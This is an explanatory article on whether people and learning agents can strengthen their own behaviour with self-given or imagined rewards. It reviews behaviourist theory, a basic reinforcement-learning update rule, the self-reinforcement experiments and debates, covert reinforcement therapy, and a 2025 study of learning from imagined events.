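# Can an agent shape its own behaviour with rewards it generates itself?

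## What is an internally generated reward?

An internally generated reward is a reward signal that an agent produces by imagining, judging or computing, with no rewarding event in its environment at that moment. In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence of a behaviour that makes the behaviour more frequent. For example, a hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often. Behaviourism, which shaped much of psychology from the 1920s until the rise of cognitive science around 1960, explains learned behaviour by such consequences. In its strong form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it places the sources of behaviour in the environment and not in the mind. Yet people also seem to change what they do by imagining outcomes, reasoning about them and judging themselves, while nothing rewarding happens around them. Whether internally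 generated rewards reinforce behaviour as food does is disputed.

A woman keeps putting off a call to her brother about money he owes her. One evening she imagines the conversation going well. She raises the subject calmly, he apologises, and they agree on a date. The next morning she is more willing to call him, though nobody has paid, praised or fed her in between. What, if anything, did imagining the conversation reinforce?

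The pleasant feeling did not reinforce the call in the ordinary sense, because reinforcement follows an action and she had not yet called her brother. It may have reinforced the imagining, which came just before it. If so, she should now daydream more, but not necessarily call him. Another possibility is that her brain learned from the imagined call as if it were a real one, with the imagined apology as its reward. It is also possible that nothing was reinforced, and she simply remembered that her brother usually gives way to a polite request. Her readiness to call the next morning is consistent with all three explanations.

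### Reinforcement and shaping

In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) gave the classic statement of the principle behind reinforcement, which he called the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

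His evidence came largely from cats that had to press a bar or slide a latch to get out of a small box and reach some fish. Their escape times fell gradually, which persuaded him that they were not solving the problem by insight. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* stresses that, on this view, the link between response and reward selects the behaviour automatically, and the animal is not an intelligent selector. An animal that supplied its own rewards would be doing some of the selecting.

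Thorndike would have been suspicious of the woman's picture. He thought timing mattered a great deal. A cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened its box after one second, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. He also denied that the idea of an act can produce the act. Nobody can sneeze by thinking of sneezing, and a child can think about getting up while staying in bed. On his view, the thought of ringing leads to ringing only if the two have gone together before without a bad result. He conceded that he could not prove this negative, and most of his case is everyday examples.

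The behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1904–90) counted responses instead of talking about satisfaction. His unit was the operant, a class of responses that share an effect on the environment. If a pigeon gets food whenever it raises its head above a certain line, each lift is a response and "raising the head above the line" is the operant. Skinner also treated thoughts as behaviour that only the person having them can observe, and called them private events. But an imagined phone call has none of the effects of a real one, so it is unclear whether the two belong to the same operant.

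A trainer can't reinforce a response the animal never makes, but can train it by shaping, which means reinforcing successive approximations to it. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first reinforces a slight turn towards the spot, then a step towards it, and finally only a peck on it. Skinner wrote that this takes two or three minutes with a hungry pigeon already used to the apparatus, even when the probability of the finished act starts near zero.

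Skinner had described shaping before he first tried it by hand, in 1943, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill (Peterson, 2004, *A day of great illumination*). The most public test came in 1952, when a writer for LOOK magazine brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to get her to run up the wall. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner paired the photographer's flash with cubes of beef until the flash worked as a reward, put horizontal stripes on the wall, and fired the flash for higher and higher jumps. This took twenty minutes, though Peterson notes that Dalmatians are notorious jumpers and doubts that every breed would have got so high so fast. Animal keepers now use shaping for more practical tasks, such as drawing blood from grizzly bears (*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*).

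In all these demonstrations, a trainer watches for an approximation of the target behaviour and rewards it. Someone who tried to shape her own behaviour in imagination would have to be both trainer and learner, and would have no actual movements to grade.

### The learning rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical score, turns the law of effect into arithmetic. A reward function is the rule that turns a situation, an action or a thought into a reward. The value of an option is the reward the agent has learned to expect from it. After each try the agent adjusts the value:

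new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose an option has a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the agent receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the value rises by a fifth of that, 0.1, to 0.6. A second reward of 1 produces a smaller error, 0.4, and the value rises to 0.68. If the next reward is 0, the error is −0.68 and the value drops to 0.544. When a reward is exactly what the agent expects, the error is 0 and the value stays the same.

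This rule is a simplified version of one in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, for an agent whose actions lead to further choices. The full rule adds to the reward the value of the best option in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose an action with value 0.5 earns no reward but leads to a situation where the best option is worth 0.68. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.99 × 0.68, about 0.673, and raises the action's value to about 0.535. An action can therefore gain value without earning a reward if it leads to a situation with a valuable option. Psychologists call a similar effect secondary reinforcement, in which something that repeatedly precedes a reward becomes a reinforcer in its own right, as the flash did for Agnes.

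The rule does not depend on where the reward came from. If imagining an apology produced a signal of 1, and if the woman's brain credited that signal to ringing, the value of ringing would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, exactly as it would after a real apology. Imagining it ten times would raise the value to about 0.95 without a single call. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question. But a person imagines an outcome using what she already expects, and if the imagined outcome is worth only what she expects, the prediction error is zero and she learns nothing. To change the value, the imagined outcome has to be better than she expects, or draw on something she knows but has not yet taken into account.

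### Where the reward signal arises

Standard diagrams of reinforcement learning show the reward arriving from the agent's environment. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) argues that this reward can still come from inside an animal, because the "agent" in the diagram is only the component that learns from reward. Everything else counts as its environment, including the rest of the animal. The part that computes the reward, which Barto calls the critic, is in the animal's own nervous system.

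Barto borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. Rewards are objects or events that bring an animal back for more, while reward signals are what reward neurons in the brain produce. Beef is a reward, but learning depends on the signal, which always arises inside the animal. His examples of triggers include a pat on the head, water drunk when thirsty, and merely "entertaining a thought or recalling a memory".

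Barto and colleagues use the same point to argue against defining extrinsic reward as coming from outside the agent and intrinsic reward as coming from inside. Most signals mix the two. The signal from food depends on both the food and how full the animal is. Curiosity is also mixed. They describe a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a program receives reward whenever its predictions improve, rather than whenever they are correct, so the reward depends on both outside events and how well the program could already predict them.

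Thorndike would probably not have objected to Barto's point that every reward signal is in the head. He guessed in 1911 that what satisfies an animal depends on how well things are going for its nerve cells. But if Barto is right, the signal's location can't distinguish internal from external rewards. "External" has to describe either the event that triggers the signal or the source of the standard that determines how much reward the event earns. One can be internal while the other is external. When a pupil marks her own spelling by a teacher's rule, her own judgement triggers the reward, but the standard came from the teacher.

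Machine-learning researchers use the word in both ways. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies rewards by where they are computed. The outside world supplies stimuli, such as a parent's praise, and a reward model inside the "organism" turns them into rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines extrinsic reward as incentives from external sources that bear directly on the task, such as goals that an employer sets. Barto's argument doesn't undermine this definition, because it depends on where the standard comes from.

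### Four cases

People run together several quite different things when they talk about rewarding themselves.

The woman could buy a cake and let herself eat it only after ringing her brother. Psychologists call it self-reinforcement when someone takes a freely available reward only after meeting a requirement they have set themselves. The reward is not internally generated, because the taste of a real cake triggers the signal. This is not external reinforcement either, if that term means reinforcement by an event the agent cannot bring about at will. She sets the rule herself, and she can break it by eating the cake first.

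The apology is imagined, so if there is a reward signal, an image triggers it. Therapists have built a technique on this idea called covert reinforcement, in which a person imagines a behaviour and then imagines something pleasant. The pleasant thing doesn't have to be a likely result of the behaviour.

A planned outcome differs from an imagined reward because the person has to believe it. Suppose the woman works out that her brother turns defensive when a request surprises him, and that a text message beforehand would prevent this. She is using a world model, her learned knowledge of what follows from which action. The value of texting first and then ringing goes up before she has tried it, and she need not feel any pleasure as she works this out. In principle, we can tell the two processes apart by changing how plausible the imagined ending is. An absurdly happy ending should work as well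 as a plausible one if the image acts as a reward, but not if the person is planning.

She can also judge that she has met her own standard. After the call she decides that she kept her temper, as she had promised herself, and is pleased. Thorndike's account allows for something like this. He asked his readers to put the left middle finger on the upper right-hand corner of the page. He argued that the idea of the movement determines "what shall be satisfying", so that missing the corner is annoying, but does not produce the movement. Similarly, a child learning to talk uses a heard word as a model, and the child's own attempts sound right or wrong by comparison.

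### Three tests

By definition, an event reinforces a behaviour only if it makes the behaviour more frequent, so a pleasant feeling alone does not qualify. Someone has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the supposed reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even presenting food to a hungry animal may have no observable effect on how often it responds. Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events as reinforcing by their measured effects. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone explains the effect by calling the event reinforcing.

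A behaviour can also become more or less frequent for reasons other than reinforcement. In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When they ran it well fed, they slowed down immediately, before they could discover that the food was now less rewarding. The change in motivation slowed them without any new reinforcement. Similarly, if the woman rings because she woke up in a good mood, the picture has not reinforced her ringing. Reward may also make a behaviour less variable, though the findings on this conflict (*Variability, stability, and the law of effect*, 2026).

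*Is the behaviour new, or an old one chosen more often?* The learning rule adjusts the values of options the agent already has. The woman knew how to ring her brother, so her picture can at most have made her more likely to do it. Skinner doubted that there is a sharp line between new and old behaviour. He compared shaping to sculpting clay, where no single step produces anything very different from what came before. Agnes had surely jumped before, even if she had not jumped up a wall on request. Novelty therefore comes in degrees, and a new arrangement of familiar actions is a weaker kind than a new movement. Barto and colleagues simulated an animal that shows the weaker kind. It starts with six actions (four moves, opening a box, eating) and has to discover that food is available only in the single step after a closed box begins to open.

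*Does the standard trace back to earlier external reward or to evolution?* Some rewards that look internal depend on earlier external ones. The imagined apology may please the woman only because real apologies have led to good things. If so, the pleasure should fade if the real apologies stop, since a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it. Curiosity does not seem to work like this. Barto cites monkeys that worked at a mechanical puzzle for hours without food or water as a reward, and babies who explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. He concludes that the reward evolved.

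Barto and colleagues used the simulated animal to test whether that could happen. They tried 54,000 reward functions on it and scored each by how much food the animal ate over its lifetime. Barto's main conclusion from this line of work is that intrinsic and extrinsic reward may differ only in degree. He also reports that rewarding behaviour that is useful across many environments, such as exploration and play, can work better than rewarding only what serves basic needs. This shows that selection could produce such rewards, but not that it did so in monkeys or people.

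Every standard a person holds has some cause in her genes or her past, so asking only whether it has an origin is not very informative. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can identify the earlier reward behind the standard, and whether the standard weakens once that reward stops. Even if it persists, that is poor evidence that it is independent of the reward. Skinner reported that a pigeon rewarded intermittently with food may respond as many as 10,000 times after the food stops.

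## Does giving yourself a reward strengthen what you did?

The woman who lets herself eat a cake only after ringing her brother could have eaten it first. Skinner thought this was the main difficulty with self-reinforcement. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he pointed out that someone who rewards himself for work could drop the work and take the reward at any moment, and wrote, "We have to account for his not doing so." His example was a man who denies himself company until he has finished a job. In *The Reinforcement Effects of Contingent Self-Reward*, a dissertation that reviews the early experiments and adds a new one, Speidel (1972) reports that Skinner wrote it would not be surprising if having company afterwards made the man no more likely to do such a job again.

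Suppose the cake gives a reward of 1 and the unpleasant call gives a reward of −0.3. Under the learning rule, after enough evenings, the value of ringing and then eating settles at about 0.7, while the value of eating straight away settles at 1. An agent that picks the more valuable option will stop ringing, even though the cake may well have made ringing more attractive than it used to be.

There are two things to explain, and Speidel separates them using Skinner's distinction between controlled and controlling responses. When someone puts a time lock on the refrigerator to eat less, eating is the controlled response and fitting the lock is the controlling response. In self-reinforcement, the work is the controlled response, and holding back from the treat until the work is done is the controlling response. Speidel treats holding back as a kind of rule-following that people learn through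 reward, punishment or example. Whether the treat then strengthens the work is a separate question, which much of the early research did not test.

### Bandura's case

Albert Bandura, a psychologist best known for studying learning by imitation, was far more confident than Skinner. In a 1969 book, he wrote that people typically set standards for themselves and reward or punish themselves accordingly. He thought that for older children and adults, these rewards and punishments may often outweigh external ones. He suggested that this may be why people don't behave "like weathervanes" when different parts of their environment reward different things.

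He and others showed that people readily learn when to reward themselves. In a typical experiment, children watched someone play a bowling game and take sweets or tokens for reaching a certain score. They then played the game themselves, usually with scores the experimenters had secretly fixed. Bandura and Kupers (1964) found that children who had watched a player with a high standard demanded more of themselves than children who had watched a lenient one. Mischel and Liebert (1966) found that when an adult applied one standard to himself and another to the child, the children settled on a standard in between.

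Direct encouragement also makes people reward themselves more often. Kanfer and Marston (1963) asked people to identify stimuli that were supposedly too faint to see, but showed them no stimuli. When participants said they had been right, the experimenter gave chips gladly to one group and grudgingly to the other. By the end of training, the encouraged group claimed a chip on 58% of trials and the discouraged group on 0.2%. Since no answer could be right, the difference came entirely from how the experimenter had treated them.

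These results explain how people come to follow a rule about treats. Bandura's best evidence that the treats strengthen the work is an experiment he published with Perloff in 1967. Children turned a wheel with a crank, unsupervised, and could stop whenever they liked. Some chose how many turns to make for each token. When a child reached that number, a chime rang and the child pressed a button to get the token. Other children received tokens automatically, after numbers of turns matched to the ones the self-rewarding children had chosen. One control group got their tokens before starting, another chose a number but got no tokens, and a third neither chose a number nor got tokens. The self-rewarding children and the automatically rewarded children both cranked significantly more than any control group.

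Speidel, who found fault with nearly every other study in the field, considered this the only laboratory experiment that clearly supported Bandura. Children who chose a target number but got no tokens worked less hard than those who rewarded themselves, and so did children who got their tokens in advance, so neither choosing a target nor receiving something nice was enough to explain the result. But Speidel also noticed that the chime told the children when to take a token, and that they had to hand their tokens to an experimenter at the end and wait a few weeks for the actual reward. The experimenter could therefore have noticed if a child had taken too many.

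Mahoney and Bandura (1972) tried to get the same pattern in pigeons. They made food available earlier and earlier in the act of pecking, until it was there before the bird had pecked. If a bird went for the food first, they took it away. Two of the pigeons then pecked before eating for over 800 test trials, although they could now have eaten first without being punished. With another training schedule, the experimenters gradually raised one pigeon's requirement to nine pecks per meal, at which point the bird abruptly stopped pecking and just ate. The experimenters could retrain all their birds after such lapses, but the birds never again resisted the free food as strongly as after the first training.

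Punishment during training seems to explain much of why the pigeons kept pecking before they ate. Riggs (1976), in *The Functional Role of Self-Administered Consequences*, trained sixteen more pigeons to peck before eating, again by withdrawing food from birds that ate early. Caplan, in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*, varied the punishment. Birds kept up the pecking better if they were more likely to lose their food for eating early, and less well if they had never had this training. This makes the 800 unpunished trials less impressive, since Skinner's pigeons also kept responding long after their food had stopped. These experiments also don't separate the effect of getting the food from the effect of having once lost it.

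### The replies of Catania and Goldiamond

In 1975 the behaviour analyst Charles Catania called self-reinforcement a myth. He held that a reward can't strengthen a response if the same person controls both. When a rat presses a lever for food, the apparatus makes the food depend on the press, and the rat can't change that rule. But the woman's cake depends on her call only because she makes it so, and she can change the rule whenever she likes. Keeping to the rule is therefore more of her own behaviour, which also needs a cause. If she keeps to it because she promised a friend she would, the promise may explain the call as well, and the cake may have contributed nothing.

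"Can't" seems too strong. If the woman sticks to her plan, for whatever reason, cake follows the call, and it tastes the same as if her friend had served it. Nothing in the learning rule prevents the value of ringing from going up. The better conclusion from Catania's argument is that the cake cannot explain why she waits for it, and that whatever does explain her waiting could also explain why she rings. An experimenter who wants to show that the cake strengthened her ringing has to hold those other influences constant.

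Israel Goldiamond, another behaviour analyst, objected in 1976 that self-reinforcement lacks an independent definition of what counts as earning the reward. In a laboratory, a machine checks whether the animal has met the requirement. In a school examination, the teacher decides, so a pupil who gets half the answers wrong cannot decide that this was good enough. Goldiamond thought a reinforcement contingency, a rule that makes a reward depend on a response, presupposes this independence. Suppose the woman rings, reaches her brother's voicemail, hangs up and decides that this was close enough. She gets the cake, and it is hard to say whether she followed her rule or broke it.

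Unlike Catania's objection, which is about who holds the treat, this one is about who judges the response. It also affects how to read the wheel experiment, because the children chose their own numbers but the apparatus counted the turns and rang the chime. On Goldiamond's view, that is an ordinary contingency whose terms the child happened to choose. He said the same of many clinical programmes called self-control, where someone other than the patient defines success. A defender of Bandura could answer that people often set themselves requirements that leave little room for interpretation, such as running five kilometres. That reduces the problem, though the runner can still change the distance partway through.

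Both objections come from a view about what an explanation of behaviour should do. Hayes and Brownstein (1986), in *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, argue that behaviour analysts want to both predict and control behaviour. A scientist can influence another person's behaviour only from outside it, so if one thing a person does explains another, the explanation is unfinished until someone says what caused the connection. Hayes and Brownstein list self-reinforcement among the concepts that can mislead people into ending their explanations too early. Asking for that cause is reasonable, but even if something outside a person causes her to wait, her treats could still strengthen her work.

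The argument was still going on when Catania (1995), in *Higher-order behavior classes*, complained that Bandura had been repeating refuted arguments for at least two decades, and called his views a variety of "creationism in behavioral science". He made the comparison because he thought consequences select behaviour over a lifetime, much as natural selection works over generations, and that Bandura neglected this process. The insult adds little to the argument of 1975, and experiments were a better way to make progress.

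### Taking away the other explanations

The early experiments show that something other than the self-given reward can easily produce the effect. Marston and Kanfer (1963) taught people to pick the correct nonsense syllable from a set, using a light to signal a right answer. Some participants then took over the light and switched it on whenever they thought they were right, while others stopped getting it without explanation. The first group kept up their performance, and the second group got worse.

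Marston and Kanfer took this as evidence that self-reinforcement motivates. Speidel's simpler explanation is that when the light suddenly stops coming on, a sensible person concludes that the old answers are now wrong and tries new ones. In a related 1964 experiment, Marston told some participants that the light would stop and that they should carry on as before. This time he found no difference between the groups. The experiment was not an exact replication, but it suggests that the instructions mattered more than the light.

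Speidel's own experiment favoured self-reward. She asked 45 students to do simple addition problems for as long as they liked. Fifteen chose between earning 5 minutes of a television detective film after every 100 problems, 7½ minutes after every 150 or 10 minutes after every 200, and pressed a button themselves when they had earned it. For another fifteen, the film came on automatically, on schedules matched to those of the self-rewarders. The last fifteen got rest breaks instead of the film, to control for time away from the problems.

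The students who rewarded themselves did 723 problems on average, significantly more than the 528 done by students who only rested. The students who got the film automatically did 827, which was not significantly more than the self-rewarders. However, Speidel stopped everyone who reached 900 problems. Twelve of the fifteen students with the automatic film got that far, as did nine of the self-rewarders and two of those who rested, so this limit could easily have hidden a real advantage for external reward.

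It is also not clear that the film reinforced adding up. Neither film group worked significantly faster than the students who rested, and a student's speed depended mostly on how fast the student had been at the start. The film kept people at the table for longer, perhaps because they wanted to see how the story ended. The film groups also had a counter showing how many problems they had done and a number to aim for. The resting students had neither, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the film from the effects of self-monitoring or having a goal. The experimenter was in the next room, and Speidel acknowledged that she had not completely removed the pressure on students to do what the experimenter seemed to want.

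Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues (1985), in *Self-reinforcement effects*, tested the influence of other people directly. Participants used self-reinforcement procedures on a studying task, and the experimenters varied whether anyone else knew the goals or the rules for reward. The procedure worked only when others knew, and taking the reward oneself did not make it more effective. They ask in their subtitle whether self-reinforcement is "an artifact of social standard setting". On this account, announcing a goal gives other people a standard to judge the student by, and the student studies to avoid falling short of it in front of them.

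*The effect of feedback and self reinforcement instructions on studying performance* (1986), by the same group, showed that rewards of the kind used in the earlier work could reinforce studying in similar students. This suggests that the earlier rewards were not simply too weak to have an effect. A self-reinforcement procedure helped only when students got outside feedback. With feedback, it worked whether or not students actually made the reward depend on their studying. Setting a goal seemed to be the important part.

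Speidel's result is compatible with that of Hayes and colleagues, although the two look opposed. The requirement in Speidel's experiment was public, since the experimenter had offered the three schedules and could see the count. The requirement in the wheel experiment was also public, so Hayes and colleagues would expect both procedures to work. In the wheel experiment, the self-rewarding children outworked those who set a goal but got no tokens, so goal setting alone doesn't explain the result. The difference may have come from ordinary external reinforcement, since an experimenter collected the tokens and controlled the prize.

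It is unclear why private self-reinforcement failed. Perhaps the students waited for their rewards and the rewards had no effect. Or perhaps, with nobody checking, some of them took the rewards early or lowered their standards. If so, a reward might still strengthen the work of someone who waited until she had earned it. Telling these explanations apart requires watching people who believe they are unobserved, without giving them any outside reason to keep the rule. The experiment would be difficult, and it would also need a comparison group with the same private goal but no treat.

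### What is left of the effect

Results from everyday problems are not much more encouraging. The psychologist Lloyd Homme suggested in 1965 that people could reward their own thoughts, for example by getting a coffee as soon as they thought about a paper they had to write. Therapists tried this with smokers, who did something they liked after having a thought against smoking. Speidel reports one study that found the method no better than two placebo treatments. In another, the smokers did better than an untreated group at the end of treatment, but the difference was gone six months later.

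Watson and Tharp (1972) reported that college students changed their habits with programmes built around self-reward. But the students also kept records of their behaviour, which can change behaviour by itself, and might make written contracts with themselves. Their course then required them to describe their progress to a professor. Some of this very likely affected what they did, or at least what they reported.

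In *Do Self-Incentives and Self-Rewards Change Behavior?*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2017) searched nine databases for evidence that these techniques work by themselves. They distinguish promising yourself a reward in advance from being prompted to take one after succeeding. This matters because a promised cake may work as an incentive for the woman's first call, whereas reinforcement would have to show up in later calls.

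Brown and colleagues found few studies of self-reward and a weak effect, and asked why a technique with so little support is so common. It may be less common in some areas than they imply. *A Systematic Review Exploring the Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* identified 21 programmes for people with chronic health conditions that included self-evaluation, and only six guided people to set rewards for themselves. A small average benefit from promising or taking treats would not show that the treats reinforced the behaviour, because promising yourself a treat also sets a goal, which could explain the benefit.

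The evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a goal, tracking progress and knowing that other people can see the result. The treat probably adds little, and possibly nothing. This estimate rests heavily on a few experiments with students, and the effect of rewarding yourself when nobody else can see the result needs a better test. Even so, someone who wants to ring her brother would do better to tell a friend when she plans to call than to buy herself a cake as a reward.

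## Can an imagined event work as a reward?

In covert reinforcement, which the behaviour therapist Joseph Cautela proposed in 1970, the reward is only imagined. A patient first practises imagining scenes he enjoys until they come to mind easily. He then imagines doing something he finds difficult, such as asking someone for a date, and immediately switches to one of the pleasant scenes. *Use of Mental Imagery in Psychotherapy* (Sheikh and Panagiotou, 1975) describes the claim that the pleasant scene makes the difficult act easier to imagine, and that the act then gradually becomes easier in real life.

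The woman would imagine ringing her brother and then imagine, say, lying on a beach. In Cautela's theory, the imagined call is like a rat's lever press, and the imagined beach is like the food that follows. Cautela and Kearney (1986), in *How to Develop Covert Positive Reinforcement*, told readers to imagine the pleasant scene immediately after the behaviour, whether they had performed it or only imagined it. They claimed that without reinforcement, behaviour won't change consistently or by much.

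An experiment can test the theory's claim about timing. A patient who follows Cautela's instructions also rehearses the difficult act, spends time relaxing, and gets attention from a therapist who expects the method to work. Any of these could help. A fair test needs a second group that imagines the same calls and beaches, but in the wrong order or far apart. If the beach works as a reward for the call, people who imagine it straight after the call should improve more than the second group.

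### The evidence on covert reinforcement

Epstein and Peterson (1973), in *Differential Conditioning Using Covert Stimuli*, found some support for Cautela. They trained 22 people to visualise one pleasant and one unpleasant scene, then had them say numbers between 0 and 100. In one group, the experimenter cued the pleasant scene after numbers ending in 1, 2 or 3 and the unpleasant scene after numbers ending in 7, 8 or 9. The other group had the opposite arrangement. The scenes significantly changed how often people said each kind of number.

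This is better evidence than a successful therapy, because the scenes depended on what people said and the two groups had opposite rules. But the experimenter's cue was a real event. Someone who hears the cue for the nice scene after saying 42 and again after 61 may work out which numbers the experimenter seems to prefer, and say more of them, even if the scene has no effect. Epstein and Peterson also noted that an imagined stimulus is difficult to measure.

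In *An Experimental Test of Cautela's Operant Explanation of Covert Conditioning Procedures*, Dougher, Crossen and Garland (1986) report two experiments in which they put college students through covert reinforcement and covert punishment. They then measured how often the students made the target responses when free to respond at their own pace. The results did not support Cautela's explanation, but patients could still benefit from the therapy for some other reason.

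Reviewers had raised doubts well before this. Sheikh and Panagiotou thought that even if covert reinforcement worked, neither Skinner's kind of conditioning nor Pavlov's, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another, could clearly explain it. Kazdin (1977), in *Research issues in covert conditioning*, questioned whether laboratory concepts carry over to imagery, and wanted researchers to check what patients were actually imagining. Sheikh and Panagiotou mention a therapist, Wolpin, who questioned his patients between sessions and learned that they often did not visualise the scenes as he had instructed.

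In *Imagery in Cognitive-Behavior Therapy*, Crits-Christoph and Singer (1981) noted that most research on Cautela's techniques consisted of case reports. Sheikh and Panagiotou describe a case from a closely related method that shows how hard it is to tell from such reports why a treatment worked. An eight-year-old boy was afraid of the dentist. For a week, at least five times a day, he imagined watching Batman and Robin have their teeth treated. For another week he imagined himself in the chair with the two of them standing by. According to his mother, he then sat through four fillings without flinching. Batman's imagined company may have rewarded him for imagining himself in the chair, but he may also have been copying his heroes or have got used to the idea of treatment.

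Crits-Christoph and Singer made an exception for covert modelling, in which the patient imagines another person performing the behaviour. In a series of experiments by Kazdin, this helped unassertive patients more than imagining scenes without the model did. Crits-Christoph and Singer also reported their own twelve-session trial with phobic patients. Some patients paired frightening scenes with pleasant ones, while others imagined themselves coping well with what they feared. Both treatments reduced the specific fear more than no treatment did, and they worked equally well. The pleasant scenes did more to relieve general distress but were not necessary for reducing the fear.

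On this evidence, covert reinforcement may help some people, but there is little reason to think it helps by reinforcement. The research also had a basic weakness, since nobody knew how much imagined reward a patient had received on any occasion.

### Choosing between acquaintances

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, avoided this problem by having people rate how pleasant each imagined event was. They could then use the ratings as rewards in the learning rule and test whether the rule predicted what people chose next.

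The experimenters recruited 50 people and excluded one who fell asleep in the brain scanner, leaving 49. Each participant listed 90 people they knew, then rated how much they liked each of the last 30. The experimenters used the last 30 because people tend to name their favourites first, and picked six about whom the participant felt roughly neutral. Two became high-reward people, two became low-reward people, and the other two were a baseline that did not appear in the task.

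On each of 96 trials, the participant saw the names of one high-reward and one low-reward person, and tried to choose the one who would bring the more pleasant imagined event. A sentence about the chosen person then appeared, such as "Sally wishes you well on your birthday" or "Sally returns your bike broken". The participant had eight seconds to imagine the event, then rated how pleasant it was. The sentence was pleasant on 80% of trials when the participant chose a high-reward person, and on 30% when they chose a low-reward person. Otherwise it was neutral or unpleasant.

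Participants learned to choose the high-reward people. Dabas and colleagues report the largest test statistic that 49 people can produce, so every participant must have chosen the high-reward people more than half the time. Afterwards, outside the scanner, participants said they liked the high-reward people more than before, relative to the baseline people. Their liking for the low-reward people did not change. Participants who had chosen the high-reward people more often tended to show larger gains in liking, with a moderate correlation of 0.40.

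### From values to choices

The learning rule gives each person a value, but something further has to turn values into choices. An agent that always picked the higher value would never go back to an option that had started badly. Dabas and colleagues used a standard rule, called softmax, that makes the better option more likely without making it certain:

chance of choosing A = e^(sensitivity × value of A) ÷ [e^(sensitivity × value of A) + e^(sensitivity × value of B)]

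Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and sensitivity measures how strongly a participant's choices depend on the values. Suppose Sally has a value of 0.8, Harry has a value of 0.3, and the sensitivity is 5. The two terms are e^4, which is about 54.6, and e^1.5, which is about 4.5. The chance of choosing Sally is 54.6 ÷ 59.1, or 92%. With a sensitivity of 1, it would be 62%. With a sensitivity of 0, the participant ignores the values and chooses at random.

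The learning rule should end up near these values. Dabas and colleagues started everyone's value at 0.5 and counted each imagined event as a reward of 1 or 0, depending on its rating. If participants rate pleasant sentences as pleasant and the others as not, Sally's value moves towards 0.8 and Harry's towards 0.3. The preference is weaker early on. After one pleasant event with Sally and a learning rate of 0.2, her value is 0.6 against Harry's 0.5, and the chance of choosing her is again 62%.

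Other processes could also produce a preference for Sally. A participant might simply get into the habit of choosing her, or might stick with whoever was pleasant last time. Dabas and colleagues fitted five models to the choices:

| Model | What drives the choice | Total score (lower is better) | Participants it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Values updated by prediction errors | 3046 | 32 |
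| Learning rule plus habit | Values and a tendency to repeat choices | 3158 | 6 |
| Habit | A tendency to repeat choices | 3578 | 11 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Whether the last event was pleasant | 5463 | 0 |
| No learning | Chance | 6613 | 0 |

The learning rule had the best score, averaging 62.2 per participant, but the combined model was close at 64.5 (lower is better). The score includes a penalty for each adjustable number in a model, because a more flexible model can fit data more easily. The penalty here is about 4.6 points per adjustable number, and the combined model has four while the learning rule has two. Before the penalty, the combined model fitted better, at 46.2 against 53.0. With another widely used penalty, of 2 points per adjustable number, the combined model would have the better score, at 54.2 against 57.0.

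So most participants probably learned from how pleasant the events were, and habit may well have contributed too. Both leading models include prediction errors, so the main claim does not depend on which is better. But a model in which pleasantness has no effect fitted 11 of the 49 participants best. None of the five models represents a participant who consciously works out the odds.

### Did imagining do the work?

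A participant could learn to choose Sally without imagining anything. It is clear from each sentence whether the event is nice or nasty, so the participant only has to notice that Sally's name tends to come with nice sentences and Harry's with nasty ones. The models cannot rule this out because they reduce each rating to pleasant or not, and the type of sentence would provide nearly the same information as the participant's feelings about it.

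The procedure that Dabas and colleagues describe lacks an obvious control, a condition in which people read the sentences without imagining them. They address this problem indirectly by estimating how vividly participants imagined each event. The estimate comes from a pattern of brain activity that other researchers had linked to vivid thoughts about the future. The pattern was clearly present for both kinds of acquaintance, and stronger for the high-reward ones. When events involved high-reward acquaintances, participants also gave more extreme ratings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, to those they imagined more vividly.

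This is good evidence that participants followed the instructions and that vivid images came with stronger feelings, but it does not show that the images caused the learning. Pleasant sentences may be easier to picture, in which case the sentences would explain both the vividness and the preference. The evidence would be more convincing if a vividly imagined event changed the next choice more than a faintly imagined event of the same kind. An even better test would include a condition that prevented imagining, for example by having people count backwards while the sentence was on the screen.

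The scans raise a similar difficulty. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that tracks prediction errors for real rewards, rose and fell with the prediction errors that the model calculated from imagined events. The fit was better when the researchers assumed that the activity lasted for the whole eight seconds rather than a brief moment. A reaction to the sentence as it appeared should be a brief burst, so this counts somewhat in favour of imagining. Still, people may keep thinking about a sentence for eight seconds without picturing anything.

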